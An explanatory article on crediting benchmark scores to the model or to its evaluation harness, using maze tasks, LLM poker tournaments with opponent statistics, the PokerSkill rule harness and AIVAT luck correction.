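# When the Evaluation Harness Does the Strategic Work: Crediting Model and Harness in Games and Coding Benchmarks

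## What an evaluation harness supplies to a model

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot move a chess piece, open a file or press a button on a games console by itself. To test a model on such tasks, researchers connect it to software called a harness, which describes the situation, reads the model's reply and carries it out. The model and harness together form what the field calls an AI agent, and the agent's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them) depends on both. It is harder to say how much each contributed, because some harnesses do part of the task. For example, a harness for a maze game can show the model the maze, or it can compute the way out and print it, and someone could label the score "navigation" in either case.

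Suppose the task is to leave a maze. The harness sends the model the rules, a description of the maze and the names of the buttons. The model replies with some reasoning and a choice, such as "right". The harness finds the choice in the reply, checks that the button exists, presses it in the maze program and reads the new position. It then sends the model a new description, and the cycle repeats until the model reaches the exit or runs out of moves. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this cycle a notation. The environment emits a raw signal x, which the harness turns into an observation o. The harness combines o with the goal and the history into a context c and sends c to the model. The model returns a proposal y, which the harness turns into one executed action a, several actions or none. The model therefore receives information about the maze only through o and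 c, and its reply can affect the maze only after the harness converts y into a.

The word "harness" has several meanings. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that in classic machine learning it meant an evaluation suite, and that software engineers had test harnesses before generative AI. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates an "evaluation harness", which runs the tasks and grades the results, from an "agent harness" or "scaffold", which lets the model act. Some writers also distinguish the scaffold, which developers assemble before a run, from the harness that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops this distinction because the software keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. The widest sense is the useful one for assigning credit. In this sense, a harness is all the software around a model in an evaluation,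 including prompts, the description of the state, tools, memory, the control loop and checks. Any of these can help the model. So can further calls to a language model, such as calls that summarise a long history, which *MedicalHarness* (2026) counts as part of the harness.

### Kinds of help

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness by function into observation, context, control, action, stored state and verification. That division suits engineers, but crediting a score to the model or the harness requires sorting the same parts by what they give the model. An "observation", for example, may be a screenshot or a route the harness has already worked out.

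The simplest thing a harness supplies is a raw observation, which is what an ordinary player or worker would get, such as the pixels of the screen or the text in a terminal. A derived fact is something the harness computes from material the model already has, such as the distance to the exit or the shortest path. Privileged information is something an ordinary player could not observe, such as the contents of an unopened chest, which the harness reads from the game's memory. Strategic advice is guidance from the harness's authors on how to do well, such as "try the branch that heads towards the exit first".

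An action filter removes options before the model chooses. Memory carries notes from one step to the next, which the model needs because each call starts with only the text the harness puts into it. With checking and retries, the harness tests the model's reply and sends it back to the model if it fails the test.

Filtering out illegal moves and having the model try again can decide games. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, in a public chess competition. The researchers had the same model write a program for each of 145 text games that recognises legal moves. During play, the program checks every proposed move, and if the move is illegal, the model is prompted again with a warning. With this check in place, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger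 Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games, and lost 38.2%. The program does not judge which legal moves are good. Whether it did part of the playing or only removed an irrelevant obstacle depends on whether knowing the rules is part of the skill under test.

### One maze in five forms

Take a maze of sixteen squares, with S for the start, G for the exit, dots for open squares and # for walls:

```
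S . . #
# . # .
. . # .
# . . G
```

A harness could give this maze to a model in any of five forms.

| Form | What the model receives | What the model still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture | An image of the board | Read the squares off the image, find a route, state the moves |
| Coordinates | "Start (1,1), exit (4,4), open squares (1,2), (1,3), (2,2) …" | Work out which squares touch, find a route, state the moves |
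| Text map | The grid of characters | Keep track of rows and columns, find a route, state the moves |
| Computed path | "Right, down, down, down, right, right" | Carry out six moves in order |
| Next button | "Press right" | Copy one word |

Many models do much better with text than with pictures. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models 100 mazes as images and then gave two of those models the same mazes as correct text grids. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 from images and 90 from text, and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 6 and 80. The Sonnet comparison is a little uneven because only the text run used extended reasoning, but Sonnet solved just 2 from images with extended reasoning. The models' written reasoning explains the gap. They copied the picture into rows and columns and then searched that grid step by step, so when the copy was wrong, they searched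 the wrong maze. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, mistook an eight-by-eight maze for a ten-by-ten one.

This gap has nearly closed in the strongest recent models. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) tested models on mazes, letting them make up to three moves at a time before showing them the updated board. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 solved 99.6% of the mazes from images and 96.4% from text, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved all of them in both formats. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, solved 46.7% from images and 84.4% from text. When it had to give the whole route at once, adding row and column numbers along the edge of the image raised its success rate from 13.8% to 38.7%, although it could have counted the rows and columns itself.

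Performance also varies between text formats. *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) tested three older chat models, including GPT-4o, on small mazes and found average success rates of 34% with coordinates, 15% with a text map and 7% with images. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that a Gemini model scored 80% on seven-by-seven mazes when the input listed which squares connect, and 16% when it was a visual grid.

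A model given a picture, coordinates or a text map still has to find the route. If the harness supplies a computed path, the test no longer measures navigation, because a search algorithm has already found the route. The score then shows whether the model can follow directions, which models can also fail to do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models both the plan and the facts for keeping a running sum, one addition per turn. Fewer than half the runs of Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, were still free of error after 15 turns. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Neither result measures the ability to find a route. If the prompt gives the next button to press, the model doesn't even have to keep its place in a list.

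Many practical designs supply more than a text map but less than a computed path. Jiang and colleagues built one in which software walks along the corridors and backs out of dead ends, while the model chooses only at junctions. GPT-4o's success rate on mazes seven squares wide rose from 2% to 94%. A second version used the same walker but left out the notice that the model was at a junction and the automatic retreat from dead ends. Its success rate was 8% with about as many model calls, so the gain did not come from splitting the task into small decisions.

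The automatic retreat makes it hard to credit GPT-4o with the 94%. The mazes contain no loops. A simple rule that always took the first branch not yet marked as dead, with software handling each retreat, would come close to depth-first search, which finds the exit of any such maze given enough steps. All three conditions in the comparison used the model, so they cannot show how well such a rule would have done with the same automatic retreat.

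### Derived facts and privileged information

Information theory gives the difference between these two kinds of help an exact form. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log p(x|y)

A harness adds computation but no information when it prints the result of a fixed procedure applied to a state the model already has in its input. For example, the state s could be a complete maze, and the procedure g could be a shortest-path algorithm with a rule for breaking ties. Each s determines exactly one value of g(s), so the conditional entropy H(g(s)|s) is 0.

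It may have added a great deal of help all the same. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show what changes without that assumption. Their example is an intercepted message in code. In the classical sense the scrambled text contains everything the plain text does, yet an observer who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. They define the usable information that X gives about Y as

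I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where V is the set of predictors open to the observer and H_V is the lowest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that any predictor in V achieves without X (the ∅ term) or with it. Decoding the message leaves the classical quantity where it was and raises the usable one. Copying a maze from pixels into characters does the same for a model that reads images badly.

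Privileged information reduces the uncertainty itself. If the same maze is dark, a player sees only the neighbouring squares. Many layouts fit that view, so even a perfect reasoner would remain uncertain about the shortest path. A harness that reads the full layout from the game's memory and prints "press right" therefore gives the model information it could not have worked out from its view. In the lit maze, the same words are a derived fact. Classifying a piece of help thus requires knowing what the model could already observe, as well as what the harness printed.

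A derived fact should help less as models improve, because a better model can do more of the computing itself. The maze scores are consistent with this, since the text grid raised the small Qwen model's score by 38 percentage points but did not raise GPT-6.1's. The same reasoning doesn't apply to seeing in the dark, so that advantage need not shrink as models improve.

### Baselines and the four-arm comparison

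Two extra measurements greatly help to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The bare-model baseline is the model's score with only the rules, the raw state and a way to act. The harness-only baseline is the score when a trivial chooser, such as "take the first option offered", replaces the model. A four-arm comparison adds the joint score of model and harness, and a floor, which is the score of a trivial chooser without the special harness. The floor can be above zero, as in the interactive test by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, where random moves solved 7.1% of the mazes.

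In the next-button version of the maze, a one-line program that presses whatever button the prompt names always reaches the exit. The harness-only score is therefore 100%, and a model that also scores 100% has added nothing. With a text map, the prompt names no button, so the program moves at random and scores only the 7% floor. A model that solves 84% from text has therefore done some route-finding. More generally, a joint score close to the harness-only baseline suggests that the model contributed little, and one close to the bare-model baseline suggests the same of the harness. If both baselines are high, the model and harness may be duplicating each other's work, which is why formulas for splitting the credit need all four numbers.

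Lou and colleagues report a harness-only result, in the sense that no model chose moves during play, though a model wrote the programs that did. In this variant of their experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs over as many as 256 rounds of revision with feedback from the games. Over 16 one-player games, the programs earned an average reward of 0.870 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and 0.673 for Gemini 2.5 Flash playing unaided. The results were closer game by game, with GPT-5.2 doing better in five, the programs doing better in three, and eight ties. If GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 inside a harness that recommended those programs' moves, the score would be very little evidence of GPT-5.2's own ability.

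The bare-model baseline also depends on a judgement about what counts as the raw state. When a program stores a maze as characters and displays it as pictures, either format is a defensible choice, and Claude Opus 4.7's baseline would be 31 or 90 depending on which is chosen.

### When help is fair

Whether a harness's help is fair depends on the claim being tested. A text map substitutes for vision but leaves the planning to the model, so it is fair if the claim is that the model can plan a route, but not if the claim is that it can find its way from a picture. *MazeEval* (2025) uses coordinates to test spatial reasoning independently of vision. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the plan because they wanted to measure only execution, but doing so would invalidate a test of planning.

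General-purpose tools are harder to credit to either the model or the harness. Rodríguez Salgado switched tools off and told the models not to use code or search programs, presumably because a model with a programming tool could write a maze solver in a few lines. But that model would still have to recognise the problem, pick a method and enter the maze correctly, so it would deserve most of the credit for the route even though software ran the search. If the harness already includes a solver, the model doesn't have to take those steps.

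A score meant to describe a finished product can include the most help from the harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). A firm that plans to use Opus 4.5 in Claude Code can go by the higher figure, but somebody comparing Opus 4.5 with a rival model needs both in the same harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, similarly recommends a standardised harness for comparing models and leading products for finding out how far capabilities now reach. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that readers commonly confuse these purposes, taking a single score as a property of the model, of the benchmark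 or of the whole agent. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) asks that anyone evaluating a harness component state what the support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it consumes. For the maze with a computed path, it would mostly be enough to state that the software found the route and that the score measures how well the model followed it.

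## Poker: opponent statistics in the prompt

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up: three together (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Players bet before the flop and again after each stage. They can fold, match the current bet (call) or raise it, and "no-limit" means they can bet everything they have. Two players must bet before seeing their cards; the smaller bet is the small blind and the larger is the big blind. The pot goes to the last player left if everyone else folds, and otherwise to the best five-card hand.

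Players can't see each other's private cards, so they have to judge opponents from how they bet. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player with a worthless hand bets $50, hoping that the one remaining opponent will fold. If the opponent folds with probability f, the bluff earns 100f − 50(1 − f) dollars on average, which is positive only when f is above one third. The bluff earns an average of $40 against someone who folds 60% of the time and loses an average of $20 against someone who folds 20% of the time. Game theory provides a strategy for the two-player game that cannot lose on average against any opponent, but a player who sticks to it misses out on much of the money that a weak opponent would give away.

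### From forty hands to one line

Experienced players summarise an opponent's style with a few frequencies. VPIP ("voluntarily put money in pot") is the share of hands in which the player calls or raises before the flop. PFR ("preflop raise") is the share in which the player raises before the flop. The three-bet rate is how often the player re-raises before the flop when someone else has raised. The big blind counts as the first bet and the first raise as the second, so the re-raise is the third. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), a set of two-player matches between models, lists the usual labels for styles. A "nit" plays very few hands. A "calling station" calls too much, so it is hard to bluff but loses chips to good hands.

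Imagine that a model has to classify Player 3 from a text record of 40 hands at a nine-player table. It has to pick Player 3's actions out of more than 300 decisions before the flop, and to know which ones count:

| What Player 3 did before the flop | Counts for VPIP | Counts for PFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folded | No | No |
| Posted the big blind and checked when nobody raised | No | No |
| Called the big blind, then folded to a raise | Yes | No |
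| Posted the big blind, then called a raise | Yes | No |
| Raised | Yes | Yes |

Say the record comes to 12 hands with a raise, 14 with only a call, and 14 with a fold or a free check. VPIP is then 26/40, or 65%, and PFR is 12/40, or 30%. Player 3 enters most pots and often just calls, which poker players would call loose-passive. A harness can do all of this work and print the result:

`Player 3: VPIP 65% | PFR 30% | 3-bet 10% | 40 hands`

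The model now only has to interpret the numbers as they are usually read. It should also account for the sample of 40 hands, which leaves a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on the VPIP. That is small enough to rule out a nit, but the three-bet figure might reflect a single re-raise in ten opportunities.

### PokerBattle.ai

Nine models, each with $100,000 of play money, played each other at $10/$20 blinds for five days in late October 2025 on PokerBattle.ai, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. The organiser described the play as language-only because the models had no tools and could not run code. But the prompt for each decision included the players' VPIP, PFR, three-bet rate and similar figures for the tournament so far, along with notes the model had written about its opponents after earlier hands. The harness's code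 therefore handled the memory and counting involved in opponent modelling.

The models relied heavily on the opponent statistics in their prompts. In SweetSoftPillow's forum thread *Poker Tournament for LLMs*, the user andreyk described the statistics as "kind of like cheating" and quoted one model's reasoning in a hand against Meta's Llama 4, "a loose passive player (64.5% VPIP, only 29.5% PFR)". The prompt gave the two percentages, but the model had to come up with the label and work out that it should bet good cards for value, bluff rarely, and take a raise from Llama seriously. It also had to read its own cards, and it made a mistake, describing its pair of tens as "middle pair" on a flop of nine, ten, nine, where the ten is the highest card. The organiser had considered printing the model's current hand in the prompt as well, but had no time to test the change before the event.

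The label can also mislead. In Ohanian's matches, GPT-5.2 looked like a calling station because it played 89% of its hands (VPIP) and raised before the flop in only 35% (PFR), yet it won more than any other model. The profiles tracked during play were also far from these figures, putting its VPIP at 66% and its PFR at 45%. Whether a VPIP counts as loose also depends on the number of players. A VPIP of 64.5% is only a little loose in two-player games, where Ohanian gives 40–60% as typical for professionals, but it is extremely loose at a full table.

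These statistics fall between the kinds of help a harness can give. They aren't privileged information, because anyone at the table could have kept the same count. For a model with all the earlier hands in its prompt, they would be a derived fact. But PokerBattle's models had only the current hand, the statistics and their own notes, and they couldn't have worked out a 64.5% VPIP from the hand and the notes alone. The harness kept the record of earlier hands and did the arithmetic for them. The model-written notes were closer to opponent modelling in the ordinary sense, though sometimes hasty. Grok, xAI's model, concluded from what looks like a single hand that Claude was passive after the flop and folded to later aggression.

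### Who won?

OpenAI's o3 finished $36,691 ahead after 3,799 hands, according to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok $28,796, while Llama 4 lost its entire bankroll. Poker researchers often measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). On that scale, o3 won about 483 and Claude about 443.

Luck can easily produce a gap that small. Suppose that a player's result varies from hand to hand with a standard deviation of ten big blinds, a plausible round number for no-limit games. Over 3,799 hands, the standard error of the win rate is 10/√3799 big blinds, or 162 mbb/hand. For the difference between two players, treated as independent, it is about 229 mbb/hand, nearly six times o3's lead over Claude. A true difference of 40 mbb/hand would take around 500,000 hands to reach two standard errors. By contrast, Llama's loss of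 roughly 1,300 mbb/hand is about eight standard errors from zero, so we can conclude from the tournament that Llama played badly.

A game theorist in the forum thread made the same point using an older match played by the poker program Claudico, where even 80,000 hands might not have been enough to separate players of considerably different skill. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique that removes part of the luck from the results and needs only a tenth as many hands for the same statistical significance. Even with this technique, separating o3 from Claude would take about 50,000 hands on the assumptions above.

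### Poker Arena's notebook

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to measure opponent reading and memory directly. They seated seven models together for 50 tournaments of 20 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips and was the only model whose winnings were clearly distinguishable from luck. Each model could keep a notebook of up to 16,000 characters and rewrite it after every hand. The prompt listed every player's VPIP, PFR and ratio of bets and raises to calls for the current session. It also included strategic advice to use these statistics to classify each opponent, for instance as a nit or a calling station.

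Models can earn some of their points by copying information from the prompt. Singla and colleagues rate each model on nine skills. A quarter of the "factual accuracy" score depends on whether the model correctly states the pot odds (the share of the final pot that it must pay to call), and the prompt includes these odds. Half of the "opponent reading" score comes from other language models, which grade the player's written reasoning and give full marks for naming an opponent, a tendency and an adjustment to it. The player can copy the tendency from the statistics. The other half measures how differently the player acts against different opponents, which requires it to act on the statistics.

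In one logged hand, Claude used both the statistics and its notebook. It held the ace and queen of hearts, one player had called and Grok had raised to $300. Claude re-raised to $700, reasoning that Grok's "13% VPIP/PFR this session" meant a tight player and that its own notes recorded Grok folding to four-bets. Singla and colleagues present this as the memory system working as intended, which seems generous. It was only the seventeenth hand of the session, so 13% can represent at most two hands played. Grok's VPIP over the whole experiment was between 21% and 29%. Claude's re-raise was also a three-bet by the usual count, so the note concerned a different situation. Grok did fold, but only after GPT-5.4 had gone all-in, so the fold is weak evidence of whether Claude had read Grok correctly.

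In the memory experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 each played ten sessions of ten hands starting with a notebook summary of earlier play, and ten more on the same deals starting with an empty notebook (600 hands in all). In the main text, the summary improves GPT's result by 114.6 chips per session and worsens Kimi's by 109.4 and Claude's by 42.5. However, the table of session results and the implementation notes swap the labels of the two conditions, which would reverse all three effects. None of the effects is statistically significant (p = 0.120, 0.099 and 0.087). Singla and colleagues conclude that memory helps some models and hurts others, but the experiment can't support that.

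Even a clean result would not have shown how much the opponent statistics helped. Singla and colleagues do not report removing them in either condition, so the experiment compared play with and without old notes, while the models apparently had a running count of their opponents' play throughout.

### Leaving the history in the prompt

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) appears to handle memory differently. Seventeen models played 20,000 hands at ten-player tables, in games of 100 hands. Vals AI wanted to see how the models adapt to each other's past behaviour, and it mentions prompts growing beyond 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which suggests that earlier hands stay in the prompt. Its results include the share of hands each model played and how often it bet aggressively, but Vals AI doesn't specify whether the models saw these figures during play. If they did not, each model had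 to do its own version of the 40-hand count. That shouldn't be very hard for the strongest models, since GPT-5 could carry out thousands of steps in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test. Weaker models might miscount, and their scores would then reflect those errors.

Opponents' names can also help a model. Models in the Vals AI and PokerBattle logs refer to rivals as Grok or Llama, so a model that had read about Llama's weaknesses could exploit them from the first hand. Singla and colleagues replaced the names with aliases such as "Player 3" to prevent this.

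Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform where models compete at games, added two-player poker in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, writes that models must infer their opponents' hands and adapt to their playing styles, but does not say what information about those styles the prompt contains. This matters because adapting is harder when the model has to work out an opponent's style from past hands than when the prompt includes a statistic such as VPIP, the percentage of hands in which a player voluntarily puts money in the pot.

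### Do human players get the same help?

Human online players use these statistics too. Tracking programs display VPIP and PFR next to each opponent's seat during play, although some poker sites ban these programs. Giving a model the statistics is therefore fair if the question is how well it would play online poker with the usual tools. The comparison with humans doesn't support the claim that the model can read opponents, because tracking programs do part of that work for humans too.

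Another user in the forum thread, vintermann, replied that the tournament was only meant to compare models with each other. That comparison is reasonable because every model got the same prompt, but the statistics may have narrowed the gaps between models by helping those that would otherwise have lost track of how their opponents played. An easy test would be to play the same deals three times: with the statistics, without them, and with them swapped between opponents. If a model does just as well with Llama's numbers printed next to o3's name, it probably wasn't benefiting much from the statistics.

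## Poker: expert rules and solvers around the model

A harness that prints an opponent's VPIP (the percentage of hands in which they voluntarily put money in the pot) still leaves the model to choose its own bets. Two other poker harnesses help with that choice. PokerSkill gives the model a short list of actions that pass a set of expert rules, and ToolPoker lets it consult a solver, a program that computes game-theoretic strategies. Measuring what the model adds in either case requires baselines for the model alone and the harness alone.

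### A fixed opponent and a plain prompt

The GTO Wizard benchmark measures how well models play without help. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). Both players start every hand with 200 big blinds. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands. Strong professionals win around 50 mbb/hand, presumably against their usual opponents.

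The prompt names the opponent and lists the model's cards, the shared cards, the pot, the stacks, the legal actions and the betting so far in the hand. It contains no strategic advice, and the model has no tools, so this setup is about as close to a bare-model baseline as is possible in poker.

| Player | Result (mbb/hand) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 |
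| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 |
| Always fold | −646 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| Random legal actions | −2,849 |

A player who always folds loses half a big blind and a full big blind on alternate hands, an average of 750 mbb/hand, but wins a little back when GTO Wizard AI folds first. Grok 4's result is statistically indistinguishable from always folding.

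Some losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, for example by treating a queen of diamonds and a nine of spades as suited. Claude Opus 4.5 once read an eight on the board as a king and concluded that the board held a pair of kings. A harness could prevent many of these errors by printing derived facts such as "offsuit".

The benchmark doesn't test whether models can read an opponent, because GTO Wizard AI plays the same strategy against everyone. It also doesn't reveal when a player is too predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, but would lose every time to one who noticed the habit. Provost and colleagues think the models have this weakness in poker, since they mix their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI does. An opponent who adapted might beat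 them by more than the table suggests.

### AIVAT: subtracting the luck

If results have a standard deviation of ten big blinds per hand, the standard error after 5,000 hands is 141 mbb/hand, which would hide most of the differences between the better models. The benchmark reduces this error with AIVAT (Burch et al., 2016), which estimates how much of each result was luck and subtracts that amount.

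Suppose both players are all-in with one card to come, the pot is 100 big blinds, and the model has an 80% chance of winning. Its fair share of the pot is 80 big blinds. If it wins, AIVAT subtracts 20 for good luck, and if it loses, AIVAT adds 80 for bad luck, so the model gets 80 either way. The corrections cancel on average, because 0.8 × 20 = 0.2 × 80.

The adjusted result of a hand, in the form that the PokerSkill paper gives, is

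v̂ = v − Σ ( E[v | s, a] − E[v | s] )

where v is the raw result, s is a situation during the hand, and a is what happened next, either a card or an action by GTO Wizard AI. Each term compares the estimated value after the event with the average over everything that could have happened instead. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, but they don't bias the score, because the benchmark knows the exact probabilities of the cards and of its own program's actions. It doesn't know the probabilities of the model's actions and makes no correction for them, so the model's good and bad decisions still count. AIVAT also averages over the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held, since the model couldn't see them and would have acted the same way.

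The corrections can be large. GPT-5.4 finished its match ahead by 290 mbb/hand in actual chips. Averaging over the opponent's possible hands reduces this to 55. The benchmark then subtracts 96 for lucky cards and 138 for lucky actions by GTO Wizard AI, which leaves a loss of 178 mbb/hand (allowing for rounding).

*AIVAT* reports that the method cuts the standard deviation to a third, which accounts for the tenfold reduction in the hands needed. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a similar reduction in standard deviation, 68%, over a million hands in which a program played itself. Needing fewer hands matters most when each hand takes a lot of time or money. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) notes that the test of the poker program Libratus occupied four professionals for 20 days, and that researchers used AIVAT methods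 to evaluate two other programs, DeepStack and Pluribus. With language models, the money goes to computation, and Provost and colleagues spent $1,915 running GPT-5.4 for 5,000 hands.

### How PokerSkill narrows the choice

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used a much more elaborate harness to test models against the same opponent. Experienced poker players among the authors wrote the harness's rules, and ordinary code applies them before each call to the model.

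The code first labels the situation. It labels a flop of king, seven and two in three different suits "dry", because few hands can improve much on it, and a flop of jack, ten and eight with two hearts "wet". It also sorts the model's hand into one of 23 classes. Fifteen cover hands that already have some value, such as "top pair" (a pair using the highest card on the board), and eight cover draws, which need another card to become strong.

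Before the flop, the code looks up the situation in one of 12 tables, such as "big blind facing a raise". The table lists how often to raise, call or fold with each hand. After the flop, the code matches the betting so far to one of about 60 scenarios, each with a note on what the betting implies. For example, an opponent who called bets on the flop and turn and then checked on the river probably doesn't have a very strong hand, because they would have raised earlier with one. This is a reading of the opponent, but it is based on theory rather than on how that opponent has played.

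The most unusual component is a pair of budgets. The attack budget limits how much betting a hand can support, and the defence budget limits how much of the opponent's betting it can call. Li and colleagues define what remains of them as

B_att,rem = B_att(h, c) − Σ w(a_t)

B_def,rem = B_def(h, c) − Σ w(a_t)

where h is the class of the hand, c is the context (including the board, the position and the size of the pot before the flop) and w(a_t) is the weight of an earlier bet. Bigger bets relative to the pot have larger weights. For example, a pair using the second-highest card on the board, with the best possible side card, starts with an attack budget of 1.8 in an ordinary pot. A bet of 66% of the pot costs 0.85, so after one on the flop and another on the turn, only 0.1 is left. That's too little for a third, and the rules say to check the river. Draws have an attack budget too, but for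 defence they have a limit on the size of bet they can call.

Finally, the code combines the budget with the scenario, the position and the remaining stacks to produce a list of "viable" actions. The model gets this list, the labels, the budget and several pages of advice on topics like bet sizes and bluffing. It returns an action, and the code checks that it is legal.

Most of the labels are derived facts, since anyone who can see the cards can work them out. The tables, budgets and notes are strategic advice, and the list of viable actions is an action filter. The filter may work only if the model chooses to follow it, because Li and colleagues describe a final check for legality and bet size, but not one that rejects every legal action missing from the list. On the budget, the prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT override ATTACK BUDGET with your own judgment".

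### One hand

Li and colleagues print a complete hand in which GPT-5.5 holds the five and four of clubs in the big blind. Amounts are in big blinds.

| Stage | New cards | Label | Viable actions | What GPT-5.5 did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the flop | None | Five-four suited, facing a raise | From the table | Re-raised to 9 |
| Flop | 7♠ 6♥ J♣ | Strong draw | Bet 25% of the pot | Bet 5 into a pot of 18 |
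| Turn | 6♣ | Strong draw | Check | Checked |
| River | 9♥ | Trash | Large bluff, small bet or check | Bet 21 into a pot of 28 |

The model had little to decide before the river. Its entire reasoning before the flop was "GTO range table". On the flop, it needed a three or an eight for a straight, and the list of options contained only a small bet. On the turn, the list contained only "check", although the budget line allowed a bet, with 4.5 of the original 5 remaining. GPT-5.5 cited the list to explain its check. The flop and turn decisions resemble the version of the maze in which the harness prints the next button to press.

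On the river, GPT-5.5 had a real choice. It had missed its straight and could win only if the opponent folded. It chose a large bluff, reasoning that the opponent's check on the turn made a strong hand less likely. This is sensible, but the prompt had already described the opponent's check as a sign of weakness and included the rule that a bluff with a worthless hand should exceed 60% of the pot. It also listed 21 big blinds as the size of a 75%-pot bet.

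A program that always took the first viable action would have made the same choices, apart perhaps from the exact bet sizes. One published hand can't show how often this happens. It would help to know how many decisions had only one viable action, and how often the model picked something other than the first.

### What the models add to the rules

Li and colleagues did test such a program. Their rules-only arm runs the same code without a language model and always takes the first viable action. Few other harness papers report a harness-only baseline like this. All figures below are in mbb/hand, and ± marks standard errors.

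| Model | Plain prompt | Rules alone | Model with rules | Gain over rules alone | Standard error of gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −132 ± 19 | −57 ± 21 | 75 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −132 ± 19 | −80 ± 29 | 52 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −132 ± 19 | −87 ± 64 | 45 | 67 |

The last column combines the errors of the two arms, so for GPT-5.5 it is √(21² + 19²), or 28. GPT-5.5's gain is 2.7 standard errors, which would be surprising if the model added nothing. The gains for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 1.5 and 0.7 standard errors, too small to tell whether either model adds anything. Averaging the three models, with more weight on the more precise results, gives a gain of about 66 with a standard error of 25, so it seems likely that models add something to the first-option program. If each arm had 5,000 hands, about 4,000 more in each would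 bring a true gain of 52 to two standard errors. At the $0.07 per hand that Li and colleagues paid for Opus 4.6, this would cost about $280.

The paper's main comparison is of each model with and without the rules. With the rules, losses fall by 57% for GPT-5.5, 61% for Opus 4.6 and 49% for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 result is also uncertain, because the difference is 83 with a standard error of 70. Li and colleagues note that all three models with PokerSkill lose less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. But the rules alone and GPT-5.5 alone each lose less than Slumbot's 194 too, so combining them isn't necessary to do better than Slumbot.

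The original benchmark provides the fourth arm, a trivial chooser without the special harness. A player who folds whenever folding is legal, and otherwise checks, loses 646 mbb/hand. GPT-5.5 alone recovers 514 of that, as do the rules alone, and the two together recover 589. Their gains clearly overlap a lot. If the gains added up, the combination would beat GTO Wizard AI by 382 mbb/hand, which is impossible on average against a perfect equilibrium strategy and very unlikely against a close approximation. Since the model and the rules do equally well alone, a Shapley split, which averages over the two orders of adding them, would give each half the credit.

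### What the error bars mean

These conclusions depend on reading the ± figures as single standard errors, but neither paper is consistent about what the figures mean. Provost and colleagues label them the standard deviation of the match in their main results table, which gives 86 for Opus 4.6, whereas their more detailed table gives 44. The larger figure is 1.96 times the smaller, so it must be the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. But the two tables agree for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, so the main table mixes two kinds of error bar.

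Li and colleagues took the smaller figure for Opus 4.6, and the caption of their results table defines ± as one standard error. However, an appendix says that all the confidence intervals in the paper are 95% intervals. If the ± values in the PokerSkill and rules-only rows were 95% intervals, the standard errors would be about half as large, and the gain for Opus 4.6 would be 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.5.

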